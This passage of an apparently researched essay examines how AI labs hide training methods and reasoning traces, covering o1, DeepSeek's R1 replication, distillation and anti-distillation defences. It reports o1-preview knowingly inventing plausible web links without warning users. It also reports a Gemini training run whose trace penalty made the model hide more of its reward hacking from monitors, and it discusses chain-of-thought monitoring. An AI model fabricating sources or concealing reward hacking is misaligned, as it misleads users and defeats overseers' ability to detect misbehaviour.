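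It would make sense for trailing labs to become more secretive as they approach the frontier, as OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Alibaba may be an example. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that in November 2026 the company launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivals the best American models, without releasing the parameters. But Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 while releasing smaller Qwen models for download, so it may simply want to charge for its best product.

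Meta published a long paper on Llama 3 in July 2024 but nothing comparable on Llama 4 in April 2025, when it was losing ground. Being near the front therefore seems to be only one of several reasons labs disclose less.

### OpenAI's loss record

Labs sometimes publish a closely guarded result while still withholding the method. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), released a record of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text after pretraining. The measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

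*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

For each of the *N* tokens in a test text, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the loss. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90, which gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so its uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wanted labs to use the measure in shared safety standards, and wrote that this was urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. That picture would give a rival that had given up on better pretraining reason to reconsider. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

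Outsiders also quickly looked for hints about the method. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. He inferred that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later stages of training. A pseudonymous commenter, gw, guessed in *gw's Shortform* (2026), partly from earlier public statements by OpenAI staff, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated over that time all at once.

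OpenAI left out the details that would have helped a follower most. It tested the models on its own code, so rivals can't place their models on the same curve. The chart also plots the results against dates instead of training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised OpenAI's "rare transparency" but asked for a version with compute. Without the compute figures, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better data or algorithms. OpenAI also hid these figures in 2023, when it plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

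Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, noted that labs rarely share such data and said he was responding in kind. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic also revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A lab trying to catch up may find this more useful than the curve, because it means that models of this quality can be trained with less computation than the lab had assumed.

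Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Faisal reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Those gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining, and a follower can't learn how to reproduce them from either company's curve.

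## OpenAI's o1 and the race to reproduce its hidden reasoning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, and first showed the public how much large-scale reinforcement learning could add to a language model. o1-preview wrote a reasoning trace before answering, sometimes for several minutes, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, started answering almost at once. OpenAI announced what the new model could do and explained why in a few sentences, but it withheld the training method and hid the traces from users. Labs trying to reproduce o1 therefore knew the approach worked and had some hints, but they had very little to copy.

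### What OpenAI showed

The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported large gains on problems with definite answers:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |

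The AIME and GPQA figures are for a single attempt at each question. The last column describes the full o1, which the public could not use until December.

OpenAI attributed the gains to reinforcement learning, which had taught the model to correct its mistakes and break hard steps into simpler ones. Two plots showed accuracy on AIME rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model used more compute to reason about each question. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, so a rival could see that multiplying the compute kept improving accuracy but not how much compute it would need.

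OpenAI also published o1-preview's traces for a handful of problems, including a crossword and a chemistry calculation, which showed how the model worked through them. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks, which suggested that OpenAI had trained it mainly on problems with checkable answers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that API customers paid for the reasoning tokens without seeing them, and that OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for a suitable problem. Customers could therefore tell from their bills how long the hidden traces were.

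OpenAI did not disclose which problems it trained the model on, how it scored the model's attempts or which algorithm it used. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) added only that the pretraining data included public material, data from partners and datasets made in-house.

### Why OpenAI hid the traces

OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw traces as its reasons for hiding them. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary instead, and API customers saw neither the traces nor a summary.

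The monitoring argument assumes that a lab can read an honest trace to find out whether a model is planning to manipulate someone. If training rewards or punishes the model for what it writes in the trace, the model may learn to write what scores well, and the trace would no longer be useful evidence. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the model to make its traces comply with company policies, and that it did not want to show users traces without such training.

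OpenAI had already tried some monitoring by having GPT-4o check about 102,000 of o1-preview's traces and replies for deception. GPT-4o flagged 0.79% of them. In nearly half of those, the trace contained evidence that o1-preview knew its answer was wrong. In one example, a user wanted more references about brownies. In its trace, o1-preview wrote that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should write plausible ones, and its reply then listed invented links without a warning.

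Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other labs from training on the traces, and he was unhappy about it because he wanted to see how the model had handled his prompts. Some AI safety researchers suspected that OpenAI gave the monitoring argument mostly to distract from the competitive one. They were also puzzled that OpenAI claimed not to train policy compliance into the traces, yet said it had taught o1 to reason about its safety rules. OpenAI partly resolved this in December 2024, when it explained that it had first trained the model on example traces that discussed the rules, and then hidden the traces from the grader that scored safety during reinforcement learning.

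Google later penalized a model's reasoning trace by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good measure of actual hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

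In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI's researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025. A model they penalised for writing about cheating stopped writing about it but kept cheating. OpenAI's worry about training pressure was therefore well founded. But the remedy is to keep the trace from the grader, which a lab can do while showing it to every customer.

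A company that shows customers its model's traces still has a reason to train them, because it wants them to be pleasant to read. DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched o1, showed users the traces and trained them to be more readable. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which DeepSeek used even though it slightly reduced performance. The lab also had people rewrite some traces in a more conversational style as training examples, mainly to improve the product. For questions about harmful content, its safety grader scored the trace along with the answer, which is the sort of training pressure OpenAI wanted to avoid.

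The monitoring argument has some merit, and "smokescreen" is a little unfair to OpenAI, which listed competitive advantage among its reasons. But a lab that cared only about monitoring could show its reasoning traces without tidying them up, and one that cared about user experience could hide them until the user clicked a button. Only the competitive reason requires a lab to refuse customers who ask to see the traces.

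### Wrong guesses about the method

Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on tree search or step-by-step grading. In tree search, a program explores many continuations, as a chess program does, and a second model estimates which ones are worth pursuing. In step-by-step grading, a second model scores each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Both guesses were reasonable. In 2023, OpenAI had published research in which a grader trained on individual steps was better at picking out correct mathematical solutions than one trained only on final answers. In the launch post, OpenAI also said o1 could reach 93% on AIME if it generated 1,000 attempts per problem and they were ranked with "a learned scoring function". This was an extra procedure at test time, but a reader looking for clues could easily have taken it as a sign of how o1 itself worked. In November 2024 a team at Alibaba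 released Marco-o1, its attempt at a similar model, which used tree search.

DeepSeek tried both ideas before dropping them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Models gave unsatisfactory judgments, and human judgments were too slow to collect on a large scale. When a model did the grading, the model in training could also exploit it. Tree search was difficult because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than moves in a chess position. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also difficult to train the second model to recognise promising branches.

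DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove that these approaches cannot work. OpenAI has never fully disclosed how it built o1, so OpenAI may have used some version of them. But Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, and those ideas were simpler than most of the guesses.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

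DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the pretrained version of its V3 model, and first made an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. A program checked each answer against the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but the quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

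The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, had the model attempt each problem 16 times. It then calculated an advantage for each attempt:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards vary. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in attempts with a negative one. The algorithm limits how much the model can change in one update and penalizes it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

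Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success has a much larger effect on the model. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve, which is one reason it needs a capable base model. When DeepSeek tried the method on smaller models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

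An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an attempt will score. DeepSeek's method instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves memory and computation.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each round, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts. The traces also grew much longer, although nobody had told the model to write more. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, but its use rose sharply after about 8,000 rounds. These changes closely resembled what OpenAI had said o1 learned to do.

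R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's successful traces, had people and V3 rewrite them, and fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of the results. It then did more reinforcement learning. Next, it fine-tuned the base model again on a larger set that included writing and general questions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, but was far better at following instructions.

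### How long the reproduction took

DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website on 20 November 2024. Users could read its reasoning traces, but DeepSeek did not yet publish the parameters or a paper. Alibaba followed eight days later with an open-weight model, QwQ-32B-Preview. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its parameters and a detailed paper, and on the same day Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5.

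| Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 79.2% (version of 17 December) |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |
| Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |

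The usual measure of how quickly DeepSeek caught up is the 130 days from o1-preview to R1. The lag between public models was even shorter, since DeepSeek passed o1-preview on this test after 69 days and R1 matched the full o1 46 days after o1's public release. The 130-day figure is still useful because OpenAI had published the full o1's scores in September, and DeepSeek could start aiming for them then. GPT-4's leading rivals had needed 11 or 12 months to catch up.

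Moonshot's result matters because it showed that two labs working separately had settled on much the same simple method, which OpenAI had kept secret. Moonshot's researchers also used reinforcement learning on long traces, without tree search or step-by-step grading.

One reason for the speed is that this training was cheap for anyone who already had a strong base model. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, or less than 12 days in all. Including the preparation of training examples, it put the total at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The total is about 5% of the chip-hours it used to train V3, and leaves out failed experiments and salaries. In the simple model of the lag, the building time *b* was short once V3 existed.

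DeepSeek had also done part of the work seven months before OpenAI announced o1, when it published its group-based algorithm in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI then showed with o1 that reinforcement learning could achieve much more than it had in public work. In the original version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and noted that no earlier public approach had matched o1.

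Google also released a reasoning model in December 2024, so at least four labs had one within 130 days of o1-preview. The success of o1 may have persuaded rivals to concentrate on the same goal, or they may have been about to build reasoning models anyway. It is hard to tell which without knowing when each project started.

The lag sets an upper limit on how much OpenAI gained by withholding its training method. DeepSeek needed 69 days to pass o1-preview on AIME and 130 to match the full o1, so the missing information cannot have delayed it by more than that, and some of that time went on training. One sentence from OpenAI saying that it had used neither tree search nor step-by-step grading might have saved DeepSeek some failed experiments, but it is unclear whether that would have saved days or weeks.

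OpenAI probably gained more time by keeping the model itself private. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning project had earlier been called Q*, a name that had been in the news since November 2023. If o1 grew out of that work, OpenAI had at least a ten-month head start before it showed anyone the results. It had also announced its next reasoning model, o3, before R1 appeared. On 20 December 2024 it said o3 had scored 96.7% on AIME, although the public could not use the model until April 2025.

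### Whether R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's contract terms forbid. It did not publish the evidence. If R1 had learned to reason by copying o1, the speed with which DeepSeek built it would be little evidence of how much it helps rivals to know that a result is possible.

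DeepSeek admits that R1 benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, trained on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of pretraining. It acknowledged that V3-Base had trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, which helped it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. R1 was also fine-tuned on some of V3's examples for general tasks, so if OpenAI's models wrote any of those, R1 learned from them too.

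But this is different from copying o1's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden the raw traces, so DeepSeek could not easily have collected more than final answers and summaries. R1-Zero's score also rose by 62 percentage points during training in which, by DeepSeek's account, the only feedback came from automatic checks, so another model's reasoning could not have entered at any stage of that training.

DeepSeek ran another test to support its account. It took Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. The model then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On the 2025 contest, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without any exposure to o1, but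 weaker evidence about R1, because 22% is far below R1's 80% and Alibaba's model could still have seen text from older OpenAI models.

The paper then went through peer review, which is unusual for a paper on a major language model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version that Nature published on 17 September 2025, gave the same account of R1-Zero's training and the same scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The reviewers could ask for more detail, but they could not inspect all of DeepSeek's training data. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested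 it was good enough without them.

Those replications are probably the best evidence, because they do not depend on trusting DeepSeek. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used similar reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to play a number game for about $30, and it began to check and revise its own attempts. Chen's remark that DeepSeek had found the ideas independently is also some evidence, since OpenAI had an interest in saying the opposite.

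OpenAI may be right that DeepSeek used some of its outputs, but both accounts could be true. Text from older OpenAI models could have made V3 a better starting point, while reinforcement learning supplied most of R1's skill at long reasoning. If so, hiding o1's traces did block the most direct way to copy them, but DeepSeek matched o1 without using that method.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

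DeepSeek's free app displayed R1's reasoning in full, which made OpenAI's short summaries look sparse. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would soon show a more helpful and detailed version. He also called R1 a very good model and said he expected OpenAI to have less of a lead than in previous years. Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, said OpenAI was reluctant to show all the reasoning because rivals would use it for distillation, but knew some users wanted to see it. He didn't mention monitoring as a reason, though he was answering informally and may not have listed every consideration.

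On 6 February, 17 days after R1's release, OpenAI expanded the reasoning display for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model it had launched the week before. Users could now follow the model's steps in much more detail, but they still did not see the raw trace. OpenAI added a stage in which a model removes unsafe content from the trace and simplifies complicated ideas. This stage can also translate the result into the user's language. A rival that trained on these displays would therefore be training on a rewritten version of o3-mini's reasoning.

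## Summarised reasoning and outputs altered to resist copying

One problem on the 2024 AIME shows why a reasoning trace is better training material than a bare answer. Two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The problem asks for how many piles of up to 2,024 counters the second player can force a win. A model trained only on the answer, 809, learns little more than that number. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints excerpts from a model's trace for the problem. The model works through small piles one at a time, finds that the second player wins with 2, 5, 7, 10 and so on, and identifies the pattern as 5*m* or 5*m* + 2. It then counts 404 + 405 = 809 such piles.

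In distillation, a model called the student learns from another called the teacher. The student trains to predict every token of the teacher's reasoning trace, so it practises methods it can use on other problems, such as checking small cases and looking for a pattern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, lists copying reasoning traces among the common forms of unauthorised distillation, but notes that people also use the same methods for benign purposes.

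### Small experiments with large gains

The s1 experiment, from January 2025, showed that a student model may need few reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, above o1-preview's 44.6%. It reached 56.7%, compared with Gemini's 60.0%, when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped.

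Two other projects used more examples. A group at Berkeley trained Sky-T1 on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. In November 2024, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already trained a larger model on long solutions obtained from o1 (Huang, Zou et al., 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*).

| Student | Base model | Training examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
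| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Shanghai model | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | tens of thousands | not given | 43.3% |

The contest has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. In Huang and colleagues' own test, their model solved 13 and o1-preview solved 12. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model that was especially good at mathematics, solved 21.

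All three students started from strong base models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Sky-T1 scored slightly lower, at 82.4%. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to reason during pretraining and that their examples just activated this ability. That would explain why the examples helped even though only 53.6% of them were correct, according to an automatic grader. It would also explain why training on all 59,000 examples the team had collected raised the AIME score by only one problem, to 53.3%. A lab with a weak base model would probably gain much less from the same traces.

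More data and a better teacher can still help. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples, mostly R1's reasoning, and the model scored 72.6%.

Copying a teacher's mathematics can also have side effects. Huang and colleagues trained a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters on 10,750 examples, half of them translated into Chinese. Its scores on two tests of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. But its score on a Chinese-language test of factual accuracy fell from 69.1 to 62.7, and on one of three safety tests it fell from 92.0 to 86.5. Huang and colleagues also warned that the teacher's ability limits what a student can learn this way. A follower that relies on copying alone would stay behind the leader, though it could get close very cheaply.

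A lab can hide only its own reasoning traces, so rivals can still train on traces that other labs show openly. Sky-T1 was trained on traces from a model that showed them to anyone, and an improved version of s1 was trained on traces from R1. Hiding traces therefore protects only what rivals couldn't learn from the best openly available ones. That may be a lot when the lab is far ahead, but very little when an open-weight model is nearly as good.

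### Google and Anthropic switch to summaries

Muennighoff and colleagues could collect Gemini's traces because Google's API returned them. Google later removed them from the API but left them in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. On 20 May 2025, at its I/O conference, Google replaced the traces in AI Studio with summaries. API customers, who had been getting no reasoning, now got summaries too.

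In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, developers complained that summaries had replaced the model's reasoning traces. One had found the traces incredibly helpful for seeing where the model went wrong. Another had used them to tune agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps, and a third planned to switch to other companies' models. Google's staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. They promised earlier notice of changes but were vague about the reason for this one, writing that product teams sometimes "have to weigh a lot of pros and cons".

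Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called hiding Gemini's raw reasoning traces "purely cosmetic", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He said that very few Gemini app users read the traces and that hiding them made the app cleaner. This is a reasonable argument for the app, but it doesn't explain why Google also hid the traces in AI Studio, where developers did read them. In a longer reply on the forum, Google even said that raw traces might become a critical requirement for all AI systems as models did more complicated work.

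Anthropic made the same change that week. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had shown users its full reasoning. Anthropic worried at the time that people could study it to find ways around the model's safety training. It also speculated that a model might reason differently if it learned during training that its reasoning would be shown. From Claude 4 on, a second model summarised the reasoning, and Anthropic told customers who needed the full version to contact its sales team.

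By late November 2026 Anthropic was showing even less of its models' reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. Some of them may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Customers pay for every token of the hidden reasoning, whichever setting they choose. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse and that leaving them out lets the answer start sooner.

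*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google also return summaries of reasoning through their APIs. It found that Claude's summaries were the most concise and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the longest. The three companies now have much the same policy, although OpenAI at first showed API customers none of the reasoning and Anthropic showed them all of it.

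Anthropic has extended the policy to what it calls connector text, the few sentences a model working as an agent often writes between actions about what it has found and what it will do next. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a smaller model shortens and rewrites any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens before the customer sees it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

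### How much a student learns from a summary

A summary can preserve much of the reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists all three divisions needed to get the answer, 21. A summary of a long trace has to leave out more, but it may still include the steps that matter.

Anthropic tested its defences by training base models on transcripts from its own service. According to rud.is, the summaries and rewritten connector text clearly reduced what these models gained in coding and hacking tasks, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic also acknowledged that the defences were not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get around them.

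Some actors try to reconstruct hidden reasoning from the text that labs show. Javaheri and colleagues measured how much a student model could gain from such reconstruction. Their teacher model, which had 14 billion parameters, was open-weight, so they could compare students trained on its full traces with students trained only on material based on summaries and answers. The students had 3 billion parameters and came from a different model family. Immediately after this training, those without the full traces did worse. But after both kinds of student went through reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared on the two harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone.

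Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Students also learned from summaries produced by Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, but the researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs problems the student can sometimes solve, as it did with R1. Examples from a better model help the student solve more problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more reliable. The examples only have to be good enough to get the student started, so losing some detail in a summary may not matter much.

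Anthropic's more encouraging results don't necessarily conflict with this. Javaheri and colleagues list Anthropic's evaluation among those that tested student models without any later reinforcement learning. The evaluation also covered different tasks. Javaheri and colleagues used only mathematics and small students in their experiments, and they avoided the companies' most capable models. It isn't known whether a summary of a long coding session is as useful to a student as a summary of a mathematical solution.

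Huang and colleagues' result also suggests that hiding the reasoning trace offers limited protection, since OpenAI was already hiding o1's traces when Huang's team trained their model. Answers to mathematics problems usually include some working, which customers want. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher and a copier may both ask for a proof, and that removing steps from it would harm them equally.

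In almost all of their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone improved a model's accuracy more than training on a teacher's solutions alone, and doing both was best. This fits DeepSeek's experience with R1. A follower that can already do large-scale reinforcement learning would get a head start from another lab's traces but doesn't need them. Hiding traces is probably a bigger obstacle for groups like the one behind s1, which had a tiny budget and did no reinforcement learning of its own. But such groups are unlikely to threaten a frontier lab.

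### Traces that are harmful to learn from

A lab could in principle show its traces again if it could make them useless as training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this while the teacher writes. The lab keeps a small model, called the proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each possible next token *x*, it calculates a score:

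score(*x*) = ln *p*(*x*) / *τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the teacher gives to the token, and *τ*, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Δ(*x*) estimates how much worse the proxy would become at a task, such as mathematics, if it were trained on that token. The lab chooses each token with probability proportional to e^score. A larger *λ* puts more weight on harming the student.

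Training the proxy separately on every possible token would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues use an approximation:

Δ(*x*) ≈ (ln *q*′(*x*) − ln *q*(*x*)) / *ε*

The proxy gives a token the probability *q*(*x*). The lab also makes a copy of the proxy, with its parameters moved slightly, by an amount set by *ε*, in the direction that makes it worse at the task. This copy gives the same token the probability *q*′(*x*). If *q*′(*x*) is higher than *q*(*x*), training on that token will tend to make a student worse too. The lab makes the copy only once, but must run both small models alongside the teacher.

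Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, with *τ* = 1. If *λ*Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second token's probability rises to 64%. Both tokens were plausible, but the teacher now usually outputs the one that is worse for training the student, which is sometimes also worse for the customer.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a proxy and student of 3 billion each. The proxy and the student came from different companies, so the method did not depend on knowing which model the copier would use. For comparison, the researchers also made the teacher's traces worse by raising the temperature. This pushed the student below the accuracy it had before any training only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher kept 70% accuracy.

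That is a much better trade-off, but a lab would struggle to sell a model it had deliberately made less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues thought even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much. They tested the method at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two weaker settings made almost no difference. The strongest setting did lasting harm, mainly because the teacher's traces had become so bad.

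More recent work tries to reduce the harm to customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only the few parts of a trace that matter most to a student, and considers whether a copier would notice the changes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these defences by whether the traces stay fluent and usable, as well as by the teacher's accuracy.

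In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) leave the teacher model unchanged and have a second model rewrite each finished reasoning trace. They searched for the rewriting instructions that most impaired a set of stand-in student models while keeping the text coherent and the answer correct. With a teacher of 7 billion parameters and three students of 1 to 3 billion, the best instructions reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both mathematics tests. Stronger students were impaired more. Paraphrasing the traces before training, as a copier might, made the students perform even worse.

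The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other, because the second model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But that second model had about 120 billion parameters, roughly 17 times as many as the teacher. A frontier lab protecting its best model has no better model to correct it with, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay to rewrite every trace.

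Ma and colleagues did not test what happens when the student goes on to reinforcement learning. Their method may hold up better than antidistillation sampling does, since the initial damage was so large, but that isn't a safe assumption. Altering traces to teach bad reasoning could also mislead developers, who read them to find out why the model gave a bad answer.

### Watermarks

A watermark leaves the student's abilities intact but lets the lab detect the copying later. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret association between a trigger and a response into 10% of the teacher's traces. A student that trains on enough of these traces learns the association. The lab can then put the trigger in a question to a suspected copy and check whether the response appears.

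The researchers ran 100 trials for each setting. With 5 questions per trial, they detected the watermark in 100% of trials for a student model with 8 billion parameters, 98% for one with 1.5 billion and 55% for one with 3 billion. With 20 questions, they detected it in at least 99% of trials for all three. Models not trained on the traces were wrongly flagged in at most 2% of trials.

Older methods did worse on the same students. One, which replaces words with synonyms, detected nearly every copy but raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials. Another, which makes the teacher favour certain tokens, had almost no false alarms but never detected the watermark in two of the three students. Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of removing their own watermark, but it remained detectable each time, and the student got worse at mathematics.

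A false-alarm rate near zero is important if a lab wants to accuse a competitor publicly or in court, but no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A positive result would also show only that a model had trained on the lab's text, which the developer might have collected by accident. DeepSeek gave this explanation for the answers from OpenAI's models in V3's training data. Ma and colleagues tested only students trained directly on the teacher's traces, and a few watermarked pages in a huge collection of web text might be too diluted to detect.

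A watermark can delay a rival only if the fear of discovery deters it from copying, because a lab can't test the rival's model for the watermark until the rival has trained and released it.

### Whether these defences stop a follower

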